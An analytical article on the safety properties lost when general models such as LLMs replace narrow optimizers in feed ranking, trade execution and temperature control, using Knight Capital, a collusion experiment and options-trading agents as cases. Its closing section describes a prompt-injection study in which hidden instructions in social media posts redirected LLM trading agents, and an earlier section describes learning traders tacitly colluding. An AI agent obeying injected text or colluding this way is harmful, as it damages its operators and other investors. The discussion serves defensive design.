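# Safety properties lost when general models replace narrow optimizers in pipelines

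## What is being replaced, and by what

Much of the software behind a website, a trading desk or a boiler is a pipeline, a chain of components in which each one's output is the next one's input. The chain usually includes a narrow optimizer, a component with a single job, such as ranking posts or setting a heater's power. It chooses among outputs of a fixed kind to improve one stated measure. A general model is instead trained broadly and takes its direction from instructions or examples. Large language models (LLMs), which read and write text, are the best-known kind. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements, are another.

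Companies and researchers have started to replace narrow optimizers with general models, and they mostly judge the new component by whether it does the old job as well. Good performance on that job does not show that the new component keeps other useful properties the old one may have had. The narrow optimizer's output had a known form and range, and engineers could often explain why it had acted as it did, prove a few things about it, and list the ways it would fail.

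### Three narrow optimizers at work

A feed ranker sets the order in which a social network shows posts. Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, describe the one at LinkedIn, a professional network with 1.2 billion members. Several retrieval systems first gather candidate posts, typically about 500 per request. For each post the ranker then estimates the probability that this member will take each of several actions, such as staying on the post beyond a set time (a "long dwell") or liking, commenting on or sharing it. A formula combines the estimates using weights that the company chooses:

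score = w₁ × P(long dwell) + w₂ × P(like, comment or share) + …

If the weights were 1 and 5, a post with probabilities 0.30 and 0.02 would score 0.40, and a post with 0.20 and 0.05 would score 0.45. The second would rank higher even though the member is less likely to linger on it. Business rules then adjust the sorted list. The probabilities come from a neural network trained on records of what members saw and did. LinkedIn trained its earlier ranker on three weeks of such records and updated it daily.

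An execution algorithm breaks up a large trade to limit its effect on the price. A fund that sells a very large amount of currency all at once will push the price down against itself. *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), a report from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes programs that split a "parent order" into many small "child orders" and carry them out over time. The simplest design, and the most widely used in the currency market when BIS surveyed it, is the time-weighted average price algorithm, or TWAP, which trades an equal amount at each time step. An order to sell USD 60 million against the yen in 60 minutes becomes USD 1 million a minute. Current versions add some randomness to the timing to hide the pattern from other traders, and may depart from the schedule within set limits to get a better price.

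More elaborate algorithms adjust to trading volume or accept every offer better than a limit price. They all involve trade-offs, because fast selling moves the market, slow selling exposes the fund to price changes, and an algorithm that waits for good conditions may not finish the order. The algorithm carries out whichever trade-off the user chooses.

The third example is the feedback controller that holds an oven or a room at a chosen temperature. It subtracts the measured temperature from the wanted one (the set point) and sets the heater according to the difference, called the error. The crudest version switches the heater fully on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm, which makes the temperature swing around the set point. The common industrial version is smoother. It is the PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative:

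u = K × ( e + (1/Tᵢ) ∫ e dt + T_d × de/dt )

Here u is the heater's power and e is the error. The first term responds to the present error, the second to the accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes three numbers, K, Tᵢ and T_d. While any steady error remains, the integral in the second term keeps growing and changing the heater's power, so the temperature can settle only at the set point.

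### How a general model differs

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The input can be almost any text, such as a news report, a maintenance log or a customer's complaint, and no engineer has to define numerical features for it first.

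People also direct an LLM through its prompt. When a trader changes a parameter to make a TWAP algorithm sell more slowly, the algorithm calculates a slower schedule from the new value. If someone rewrites an LLM's prompt for the same purpose, nothing in the mechanism just described forces the output to comply.

The output is also sampled, so two runs on the same input can differ. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran every order eight times in *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?* to reduce the effect of this variation. Always choosing the most likely token removes most of the variation, but it does not narrow the range of outputs the model could produce when the input changes.

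### Four properties at stake

A component's action space is the set of outputs that the rest of the system will accept and carry out. It is bounded when someone can specify that set in advance, as with a heater whose power runs from zero to its maximum. An LLM that recommends films in free text has no such bound, and may name a film the service does not carry.

Interpretability is how far a person can trace a decision to its causes inside the component. When a plain TWAP algorithm sells USD 1 million in a given minute, anyone can redo the division that produced that amount. A neural feed ranker with hundreds of inputs is far harder to interpret, so replacing some narrow optimizers loses little interpretability.

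A system is verifiable to the extent that someone can prove a stated property for all allowed inputs, rather than only observe it in tests. The argument about the integral term is a small proof of this kind. It covers every oven whose temperature settles and whose heater has spare power, including untested ovens.

A failure mode is a particular way a component goes wrong, with its cause, sign and effect. Failure modes are predictable when engineers can list them before the component runs. For instance, BIS points out that a TWAP algorithm does not respond to market conditions, so a fast schedule will move the price sharply if there are fewer buyers than expected. A trader can anticipate this failure and watch for it.

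### What "replacement" can mean

People use the word for quite different changes. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, reviewed 186 papers on whether language-based models can take over from specialized machine-learning architectures, and separated eight senses in which one might "replace" the other. Five matter here:

| Sense | What it requires | Rezaee's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Comparable predictive performance | Sometimes, where labelled examples are very few |
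| Practical | Comparable cost, speed and calibration in use | No |
| Robustness | Comparable behaviour on unfamiliar or disturbed inputs | No |
| Structural | The same built-in property of the task, such as indifference to order | No |
| Orchestration | Directing specialized models effectively | Yes, increasingly, but this is not replacement |

The other three concern the number of training examples, the computation needed for equal accuracy, and the range of tasks one model covers without redesign.

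Structural replacement is the most relevant to safety. A ranker that scores each post separately will, by design, give a post the same score wherever it appears in the incoming list, so this property doesn't need testing. An LLM that reads the whole list as text doesn't guarantee this, because its computation depends on the order of its tokens. In one experiment in Rezaee's review, Fatemi and colleagues gave an LLM the same graph problems in different wordings, and its accuracy varied by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task.

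Matching outputs do not show that a general model performs the same computation as the specialized model it replaces. Rezaee argues that the general model may instead remember the answers from training or have information that the specialized model lacked. Tan and colleagues, whose work Rezaee's review covers, removed the language model from three well-known LLM-based forecasting systems. The stripped versions did better in most comparisons across thirteen datasets, so the language model had not been the source of the accuracy. A good score in a side-by-side trial therefore supports functional replacement and very little else. Only one person screened the papers in the review, and they deal with data such as tables, graphs and images rather than feeds, orders or heaters, so it is safer to apply the review's distinctions to pipelines than its conclusions.

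Replacements also differ in the general model's role in the pipeline. It may make decisions live, or it may supply inputs to an older component that still makes them. The pipeline can also use a task-specific model that borrows only the general model's architecture. LinkedIn has tried all three arrangements on the same feed.

In the system Hertel and colleagues call the LLM-Ranker, a language model made ranking decisions live. Engineers wrote out the features of a candidate post as text, added a question such as whether the member would click on it, and fine-tuned an LLM to answer yes or no. They used the strength of the "yes" as the probability of a click. Early offline results were promising, but the system never beat the existing ranker with real members. It handled posts from outside a member's network well but posts from inside it badly, because the strength of a relationship is hard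 to put into a prompt. It also used plain numbers, such as a count of likes, unevenly.

LinkedIn also uses a small LLM to provide input to its ranker. Each day the LLM condenses members' profiles into lists of numbers, which the ranker uses alongside its other inputs. This raised the ranker's accuracy by more than 2% for members with fewer than ten past actions, about whom it otherwise had little data. A fine-tuned LLM can also work one stage earlier. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) describes one that finds candidate posts for a later component to rank.

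The ranker that now serves most of LinkedIn's feed is a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, but it learned from members' interaction histories and takes no written instructions. It uses two tokens for each past post, where the LLM-Ranker needed hundreds. In trials against the previous ranker, it raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%. *From Features to Transformers* (2025) describes an earlier LinkedIn design of the same family, which outperformed its predecessor with 7 input features instead of hundreds. Both models are still narrow optimizers. Announcements of "generative" or "transformer-based" ranking often describe models like these, so they are not reliable evidence about general models.

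Some systems fall between these categories. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix ranker that starts from a real LLM and reads viewing histories as text. Its designers added an output stage that scores every title in the catalogue in a single pass, so in use the ranker generates no text and draws no samples. This restores a bounded action space, but the other three properties still have to be checked. The design also fits Rezaee's observation that specialization tends to move elsewhere in a system when a specialized model disappears, since the ranker depends on the added scoring stage and on separate reward models that Netflix already had.

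Shen and colleagues narrowed an LLM's output in another way. In their trading system, PACE, the LLM looks at recent prices and returns a score z between −1 and 1. Ordinary code turns the score into an order:

quantity = (1 + 0.5 × z) × TWAP quantity

Every order is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the size that the even schedule would have traded. A second formula mixes an even split of the parent order with the LLM's preferred split, which gets at most 30% of the weight. The LLM makes decisions in real time but never writes an order itself.

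Control engineers make a similar distinction. The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) separates indirect support from direct use inside the control loop, and notes that direct use is rarely tested on large or safety-critical plants. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes an LLM that adjusts a controller's parameters, such as K in the formula above, without otherwise changing the controller.

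### Why firms make the change

Hand-tuning is labor-intensive, and the work grows with the product. Li and colleagues report that Netflix's established ranker uses thousands of engineered features, and that adding a new type of content, such as games or live events, can require new features, a new model design and new infrastructure. With an LLM, much of that work becomes choosing what to write in the input. LinkedIn had a similar aim for *360Brew* (2025), a single model with a text interface that matched or beat the production systems on more than 30 prediction tasks. Those results were offline, and the LLM-Ranker shows that a model that looks promising offline can still be far from succeeding with real members.

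Text also lets people ask for things that a fixed set of features cannot express. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) puts an LLM layer over a conventional ranking so that users can say in their own words what they want to see. The layer first has to translate the ranker's numerical codes into descriptions that the LLM can read.

In trading, general models are attractive because they need neither a fixed model of the market nor training for each task. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, describe a wider move from models that predict prices to agents that place trades. The evidence is still thin. Of the 80 systems they examined most closely, 47 reported explicit transaction costs, and *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026) finds that most studies of order execution rely on backtests, replays of past data or dry runs. In one such study, the better version of PACE beat TWAP by 1.02 basis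 points (hundredths of a percent) on Shenzhen market data from April 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 2.12. The LLM calls cost about USD 30 for orders worth USD 35.6 million, so cost, which counts against LLMs in feed ranking, hardly matters here.

For physical systems, *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) names hard-to-model processes and tasks that call for high-level reasoning as uses for LLM controllers. It also counts the LLM's written reasoning as an advantage, though that reasoning may not be what caused the action.

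At Netflix, at least, better performance is a surprisingly weak motive for replacing the established ranker with GenRec. In a four-week trial on about 10% of the company's traffic, GenRec improved the core online measure by 0.006%, which was statistically significant at that scale. Its final training stage used about one-fortieth as many labelled examples as the established ranker, but that figure leaves out the earlier stage in which Netflix adapted an open-source LLM to its own data. Li and colleagues report that, without such adaptation, LLMs in this role favour globally popular titles, invent titles outside the catalogue, ignore business constraints and personalize poorly. The established ranker could not invent titles, so Netflix had to rebuild that limit for GenRec.

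## Listing what the existing optimizer guarantees

The catalogue limit that Netflix had to rebuild is one of many properties an old component may have by design. Listing these properties before changing anything lets a team decide which ones to rebuild, rather than risk learning about them from failures.

The list is hard to write. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane tried a learned controller in place of a rule-based one at two commercial cooling plants. The facility managers could tell whether any particular situation broke a limit, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance. After many discussions, the list had 59 limits on the settings the controller could choose and 24 on the resulting sensor readings.

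The list still contained mistakes. In some control cycles the limits contradicted each other and left the new controller with no permitted action. The engineers also regularly compared the two controllers' decisions. Several times they found the old one doing things the list prohibited, and they then relaxed the list. It is therefore best to check a draft inventory against what the old component does while that component is still running.

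### Where each property comes from

Each entry should name a property and whatever makes it true, because the replacement may take that away.

Some properties come from the output format. If a ranker returns one score for each post it receives, it can't introduce a post of its own, however poor its scores are. This property survives replacement if the new component must use the same format and ordinary code rejects any other output.

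A proof gives stronger assurance, but only for a particular mechanism. The earlier argument about the integral term applies only to a controller that has one, and it assumes that the heater has spare power. The inventory should record such assumptions next to the property.

Tests support a property only for the cases they cover and the quantity they measure, so an entry that says only "tested" leaves out necessary information. Luo and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a cooling plant's energy use. It was accurate on past data even though its predictions did not depend on the settings it was supposed to help choose, because the old controller had rarely varied them. The usual measure of prediction error did not reveal the problem. The engineers found it by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected, for instance that two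 chillers use more energy than one when the building needs little cooling.

Sometimes the only evidence for a guarantee is the operating record. Ten years without a serious incident are good evidence about the conditions of those years, but weaker evidence about a market crash or heatwave that didn't occur during them. A team will also find the old component's faults in the record, and these belong in the inventory too.

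The last source, a neighbouring component, is the easiest to overlook because the evidence is in someone else's code. In the two cooling plants, the building management system checked every setting and could change it before it reached the equipment. Neighbouring components can also depend on the optimizer. If the software after a ranker expects exactly one number per post, a missing score may stop the page from loading, even though no document lists "always returns a complete set of scores" as a safety property.

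### Guarantees that nobody wrote down

Engineers tend to leave out properties that were common to the old kind of component, such as repeatability. Trane's rule-based controller was deterministic, so the same readings always produced the same settings. Repeatability lets an engineer reproduce a fault, and one test run is enough to show what the component does with a given input. Some narrow optimizers lack this property. Many execution algorithms randomize their timing on purpose, and a ranker retrained daily gives repeatable scores only until the next update.

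Bounded response time is another guarantee. A PID controller does the same few sums in every cycle. The learned cooling controller had to decide within one minute of receiving new readings, and its designers capped the search at about 100,000 candidate actions. An LLM's response time depends on how much it writes.

The inputs of narrow optimizers are mostly numbers, which can be wrong. Luo and colleagues found sensors that had stuck at one value, gave physically impossible readings or used different units from the limits. But no value in a temperature field can change the controller's set point or give it a new task. A model that reads free text may treat part of that text as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection.

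Finally, a narrow optimizer has a stated objective. LinkedIn's staff can read the weights in the ranking formula and argue about them. In the cooling plants, the objective was to minimize energy use. A prompt can also state an objective, but the model won't necessarily produce the output that best serves it.

### The inventory for three components

The table applies these questions to a feed ranker like LinkedIn's, a TWAP algorithm without randomized timing, and a PID temperature controller. The brackets give the source of each property. "Formula" means anyone can confirm the property by reading the formula or code, which is the simplest kind of proof.

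| Property | Feed ranker | TWAP algorithm | Temperature controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted outputs | One score per supplied post (output format) | Equal orders at set times (formula) | Power between zero and the maximum (neighbour: the heater) |
| Combined effect of many outputs | More engagement than the previous ranker (tests) | Sales add up to the parent order, if the count of completed sales is right (neighbour) | If the temperature settles, it settles at the set point (proof) |
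| Same input, same output | Until the next update (tests) | Yes (formula) | Yes, for the same history of errors (formula) |
| Response time | Similar for every request of the same size (tests) | A few sums per order (formula) | A few sums per cycle (formula) |
| No instructions in the inputs | Text arrives only as lists of numbers (input format) | Quantities, prices and times only (input format) | Temperatures only (input format) |
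| Stated objective | Weighted sum of predicted actions (formula) | An even pace until the deadline (formula) | Zero error (formula) |
| Not guaranteed | That high-ranked posts are true or good for the member | A fair price when buyers are scarce | A safe temperature if the sensor is wrong |

The heater enforces the bound on the temperature controller's output. The PID formula can produce a value above the heater's maximum, but the heater cuts it off, so the bound will hold for any controller connected to the same heater. The guarantee about the set point comes from the controller itself and will be lost when the controller is replaced.

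The bottom row is as important as the others because it keeps a team from assuming the old component gave protection it never did, or blaming its replacement for a gap that was always there. The TWAP entry about completed sales also deserves attention, because a broken count of this kind once cost a broker several hundred million dollars.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. Its automated order router split parent orders into smaller child orders, as an execution algorithm does. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the firm after the router malfunctioned on August 1, 2012.

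The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the cause back to 2003, when Knight stopped using a router function named Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg used a counter to determine when a parent order was complete and it should stop sending child orders. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the on/off flag that had once started Power Peg. A technician did not install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

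When trading opened on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which now had no working counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short $3.15 billion, and it lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so other investors got the wrong prices too.

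Knight lacked several limits that could have contained the fault. It did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and it had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. The unexplained trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The main risk screen raised no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when volume was high. Knight capped order prices, but the cap didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.

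From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. During the incident, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

Knight's compliance department had already made an inventory in 2011, listing the firm's existing controls and confirming that they worked. According to the SEC, the exercise did not cover what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Later that year another desk lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data, and Knight fixed that system without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders. An inventory therefore also needs to identify what would stop each component if it repeatedly produced the worst output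 its format permits. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

The router was ordinary code that a programmer could read line by line. Each child order was normal. The harm came from the number of orders, which a limit on the size of a single order does not restrict.

### Traders that learned to collude

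Knight's router had a fault, but narrow optimizers can also do harm when each works as designed. The clearest demonstration comes from a simulated market. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether simple learning algorithms would compete if nobody instructed them to do otherwise.

In the main version, two traders deal in a new asset each period. Both know the asset's true value, and each chooses one of 15 order sizes. Simulated noise traders buy and sell at random, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total of all orders. A trader earns the difference between the true value and the price, multiplied by the size of its order. Large orders push the price toward the true value, which reduces both traders' profits. Both earn more if they both place smaller orders, but either could gain in the short run by placing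 larger ones while the other does not.

The traders use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Each keeps a table with an estimate, Q, of how much it will earn from order size x in situation s. The situation consists of the last price, the last asset's value and the present asset's value. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

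new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [ profit + ρ × (best Q in the next situation) ]

Here α is the weight on new experience, set at 0.01, and ρ is the weight on future profits, set at 0.95. The program mostly chooses the order size with the highest Q. At first it often picks at random to explore, and it does so less as training continues. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and stopped a run only when neither trader's strategy had changed for a million periods.

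Dou and colleagues measured the outcome on a scale from 0, where the trading programs compete fully, to 1, where they act like a single monopolist. With little noise, the average was about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. The programs had settled on small orders and learned to respond to large price movements. They didn't react when the experimenters pushed the price slightly. After a bigger push, both traded aggressively in the next period, less aggressively in the one after, and then returned to small orders. This response makes it unprofitable for either program to abandon small orders. To test whether it caused the collusion, the experimenters removed the last price from the information the programs used, and the collusion measure fell to zero.

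With a lot of noise, a trader could no longer tell from prices what the other had done, yet profits stayed above the competitive level. This time the cause was a bias in the learning, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". If a trader places a large order and random buying or selling moves the price against it, the loss lowers the program's estimate of what large orders are worth. The program then stops choosing them, so it never runs the trials that would correct the estimate. A lucky profit has no lasting effect, because the program repeats the order and soon learns its true value. Large orders are more exposed to bad luck, so both traders end up avoiding them. When the experimenters forced one trader to place a larger order, the other did not react.

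Both mechanisms made the market worse for everyone else. It became less liquid, meaning a given order moved the price further, and prices reflected the assets' true values less accurately. Both mechanisms weakened as the number of informed traders increased.

Some of the criticism is about the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that it means a secret agreement and can't exist without agreement or intent. This is a fair point about blame, but it makes no difference to an investor who gets a worse price. The lack of an agreement may even make the problem harder to police. Goldstein told Rogelberg (2025), in *'Artificial stupidity' made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*, that regulators have looked for communication between traders, and that nothing in the programs' code mentions collusion.

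A more serious limitation is how little the experiment resembles real trading. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, in a market whose rules never changed. The experiment shows that such behaviour can arise, but not how often. In a follow-up that Goldstein (2026) presented at a European Central Bank forum, algorithms that could plan ahead traded aggressively together to create price bubbles and then sold together, producing something like a crash.

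These traders would have done well in the inventory above because they had 15 permitted outputs, numerical inputs and an explicit objective. Each trader's table was also small enough to print, with 46,500 entries by the sizes that Dou and colleagues give. The problem appears only when two of them share a market, so the inventory should also record which other optimizers the component interacts with and whether anyone has tested them together.

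### Harm within a permitted output

A feed ranker can only reorder the posts it receives. But 500 posts have about 10¹¹³⁴ possible orders, and a check on the output's format will accept all of them. The order members see depends on the objective.

With the earlier weights of 1 for a long dwell and 5 for a like, comment or share, a helpful post with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.02 scores 0.50. A post that starts a quarrel might have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10, for a score of 0.70. It ranks above the helpful post because the formula weights an angry comment the same as a grateful one. If the company wants fewer quarrels, it has to change the weights, predict something else or add a rule. More accurate predictions won't help, and a more accurate ranker may find the quarrels faster. Training can reinforce the pattern, since the ranker learns from how members responded to posts that earlier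 rankings showed them.

Rankers of this type were partly opaque well before companies tried replacing them with LLMs. The final sum shows that the second post ranked higher because of its 0.10, but not why the neural network produced 0.10 rather than 0.02. The cooling model that ignored its own settings was also a narrow neural network, and its designers needed specially built tests to notice the problem. A team that replaces a deep-learning ranker can lose the readable sum if the new model returns an ordering without separate probabilities.

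### A learned controller with limits around it

Opaque optimizers have nevertheless run important equipment. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes one example, DeepMind's system for cooling Google's data centres. The 2016 version only made recommendations, which operators carried out by hand, but the 2018 version adjusted the cooling itself. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system then chose the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that met its safety limits.

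The designers included safeguards in case the networks were wrong. The system discarded any action in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against limits that the operators had defined. The data centre's local control system then checked the chosen action against its own limits. If the controller still broke a limit, the plant switched automatically to a neutral state, with a gradual handover to avoid sudden changes. Operators could return to the old on-site rules at any time. DeepMind also confined the system to a narrower range of conditions than the equipment could handle, and accepted smaller savings as a result. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the safeguards had to act, so their account is better evidence of how the system was designed than of how reliable it was.

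An inventory would show that most of this system's safety properties come from components neighbouring the neural networks. Replacing the networks with a general model would leave the local checks and the old rules in place but remove the confidence estimate, because it came from the networks.

### Comparing with the component in use

Luo and colleagues, whose algorithm resembles the one from the data centres, made a fair comparison between a learned controller and a rule-based one. For three months at each site, the two controllers ran the plant on alternate days. The engineers left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It kept the sensor readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based one did.

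The old controller also broke the limits, partly because some of them were too tight. Requiring perfect compliance from the replacement would have held it to a standard that the plant had never met. The inventory should therefore record each property's source and how often the property has held in practice, and the replacement should be judged against that rate. The component in use includes the checks and fallbacks around it, so a trial that removes them for only one side is also unfair.

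Some standards still apply even if the existing optimizer has a poor record. Knight's router had no limit on its total orders, and a firm that found the same gap today should add a limit whether it keeps its optimizer or replaces it.

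## Comparing what each component can be made to do

Knight's router could send millions of unwanted orders because no component after it rejected them. The actions a component can be made to take depend on what the downstream code accepts and on the permissions of the account or machine behind that code. Either of these often changes when a general model replaces a narrow optimizer, because a general model is more useful when it can reach more of the system, but the replacement doesn't require such a change.

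### Counting outputs

A ranker that picks one post from N candidates has N possible outputs, which would be about 500 at LinkedIn. An LLM with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000 options at every step. In 20 tokens, roughly one sentence of English, the number of strings it could write is

100,000²⁰ = (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

The number of possible outputs is a poor guide to the danger, though. A ranker that orders all 500 posts has far more possible outputs than the LLM, but each is an arrangement of posts that another component supplied. The LLM's possible outputs include titles of films that don't exist, strangers' phone numbers and commands that delete files. These do no harm until a person or a program acts on them, so a better guide is what the next component would do with the worst of them.

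That component is often a parser, a program that turns text into commands. Suppose a parser accepts only three calls, which buy 100 shares of one company, sell 100 shares, or do nothing. Nearly all of the 10¹⁰⁰ strings now produce an error, and the rest produce one of three actions. In general,

possible actions = (actions the parser can produce) ∩ (actions the account permits)

where ∩ means that an action has to be in both sets. An engineer can work out both sets from the parser's code and the account's permissions, without running the model. The answer covers every input and stays true when the supplier updates the model. The formula in the trading system PACE limits orders in the same way, as long as the code rejects any score outside the permitted range. A general model behind a parser like this can do less harm than Knight's ordinary code did.

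Errors need a defined result too. If the code repeats the previous order whenever it can't parse the model's text, any unparseable text will trigger an order.

Useful additions to the parser quickly enlarge the set again:

| What the parser accepts | Possible actions per step |
|---|---|
| Buy or sell 100 shares of one company, or do nothing | 3 |
| The same, for any number of shares from 1 to 1,000 | 2,001 |
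| The same, for any of 5,000 companies | 10,000,001 |
| The same, with a 20-token note on each order | About 10¹⁰⁷ |

The note may be harmless in a log that only engineers read, but it could do harm if it goes to a customer or to another LLM that may act on it. Tools, which are functions the model can call, raise the same problem when they take free text. If a tool runs any code the model writes, the parser accepts it as a single permitted call, and the model is limited only by what that code can access.

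Credentials can change the action space even if the parser stays the same. In an account that holds 100 shares, a call to sell 100 closes the position. In an account that holds none but may borrow shares, the same call opens a short position, a bet on a falling price with no upper limit on the loss. Repeated calls also widen the range of possible outcomes. A model that makes one of the three calls every minute can produce 3³⁹⁰, or about 10¹⁸⁶, different sequences of calls in a 390-minute trading day, including one that buys 39,000 shares.

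### A spread with a missing half

Options trading provides the best evidence on how developers and brokers set these boundaries. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, called the strike, on or before a set date, and a call option gives the right to buy them. The seller collects a payment, called the premium, and must complete the trade if the buyer uses the right.

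Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, measured what LLM agents can do with such contracts. Their central example is a bull put spread, a trade that profits if a share price holds steady or rises. The trader sells a put with a strike of $100, buys another with a strike of $95, and keeps a net premium of $1 per share. If the price falls below $95, the second put gains a dollar for every further dollar lost on the first. The most the trader can lose is (100 − 95 − 1) × 100 = $400. Without the second put, the trader may have to pay $100 each for worthless shares, and the maximum loss is (100 − 1) × 100 = $9,900.

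| Share price at expiry | Result with the protective put | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | +$100 | +$100 |
| $97 | −$200 | −$200 |
| $95 | −$400 | −$400 |
| $90 | −$400 | −$900 |
| $50 | −$400 | −$4,900 |
| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 |

The calculation keeps the premium at $1 in both columns. An agent that never bought the second put would not have paid for it, so its real losses would be slightly smaller.

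At any price of $95 or above, the two positions pay the same. Both involve selling the same number of puts with the same view of the market, so a check on the order's size or direction will pass both. The risk is greater with calls. Someone who sells a call without protection must deliver shares however high their price has risen, and that price has no ceiling, so limiting the number of contracts does not limit the possible loss.

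A TWAP algorithm can't drop half of a spread, because its parent order fixes what to trade and in which direction. An options agent may choose the direction, the strike, the expiry date, the volatility it pays for and the combination of contracts. Wang and Saxena point out that misleading text can corrupt the other four choices while the direction stays correct.

### What 26 options agents can do

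To find out how common such agents are, Wang and Saxena ran six searches on GitHub and screened the 765 resulting projects. In 215 of them, an LLM makes, proposes or approves decisions about options, or can do so through an interface built for it. Developers created 198 of these in 2026, and 129 appeared in the two weeks around one hackathon. Wang and Saxena also found eight interfaces that brokers publish for customers' agents.

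They scored 26 systems in detail: all eight broker interfaces, two academic designs, the seven eligible open-source projects with at least 20 GitHub stars, and nine less popular projects chosen to cover a range of designs. They looked for 18 safeguards in each system's public code and documents. A safeguard got full marks only if it was a hard limit, enforced by something outside the model whatever the model outputs. A restriction stated only in the prompt got partial marks.

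Of the 26 systems, 22 can place orders, and 10 of those 22 enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model. That figure overstates how common such limits are, because six of the ten are among the less popular projects that Wang and Saxena selected for their designs. In the groups they covered completely, only 4 of 15 enforce one. Thirteen of the 26 systems can incur an unbounded loss, including six of the eight broker interfaces, and 17 can trade without human approval of each order. None of the 26 authenticates its text sources or checks its market data against an independent feed.

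The worst case often depends on the account rather than the agent. Two open-source programs, tasty-agent and schwab-mcp, accept orders to sell options without checking for a protective position. They can lose without limit, but only if the connected account allows unprotected sales. The broker Alpaca rejects such sales from every customer. Since 136 of the 215 projects name Alpaca, its rule limits the worst case for most of them, whatever their own code checks. Losses can still be large, because an agent that sells a put backed by cash may have to spend that cash on shares that are falling.

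Other boundaries provide little protection. The broker Webull's interface contains limits on order size, but the code that validates option orders never calls them, much like Knight's unconnected account limit. At tastytrade, an order must first pass a trial run, which the agent can request and confirm by itself. Interactive Brokers and TradeStation require the customer to approve every order, but Wang and Saxena still count both as unbounded. A customer may not notice that half of the spread is missing if the order looks routine and brings in a premium. Four of the 13 unbounded systems cap the size of an order, but the potential loss on an unprotected call is still unlimited.

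One of the hackathon projects, alpaca-options-agent, shows how small a general model's action space can be. Ordinary code screens each trade first, and the LLM can only decline a trade that has passed, so the worst it can do is turn down good trades. Each spread goes to the broker as a single order, so the agent can't send one half without the other. The project had no stars when Wang and Saxena looked, and it trades only in a simulated account.

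These scores describe documents and published code at one moment, and one person assigned them, partly with help from an LLM. A running system may have safeguards that its documents leave out, and some listed safeguards may be switched off. Wang and Saxena found no public report of a real loss by an autonomous options agent. Most of the agents took over choices from a customer, not from a narrow optimizer. They are evidence of what happens when someone connects a general model to a broker's whole order interface. A team that puts the model in the old component's place, with the old component's permissions, starts out much safer.

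### Text that acts as an instruction

Replacing a narrow optimizer with a general model can also let outsiders do more through the component's inputs. Many people write posts to score well with a feed ranker. But the ranker receives the text only as lists of numbers, and if it scores each post separately, the author can change only that post's score. An LLM reads the post in the same sequence of tokens as its operator's instructions, which makes prompt injection possible. The author may then be able to influence any action the model can take.

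*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a team of LLM agents that read prices, news and social media to decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold. The test covered Bitcoin and four large US stocks over 61 trading days in early 2026. When the experimenters added hidden instructions to a tenth of the social media posts, the team switched to the decision the experimenters wanted in 24% to 30% of the cases where it would otherwise have decided differently. Invented news stories without instructions had the same effect in 19% to 22% of cases. The gap is too small to show that instructions work better than invented news. The agents also ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model.

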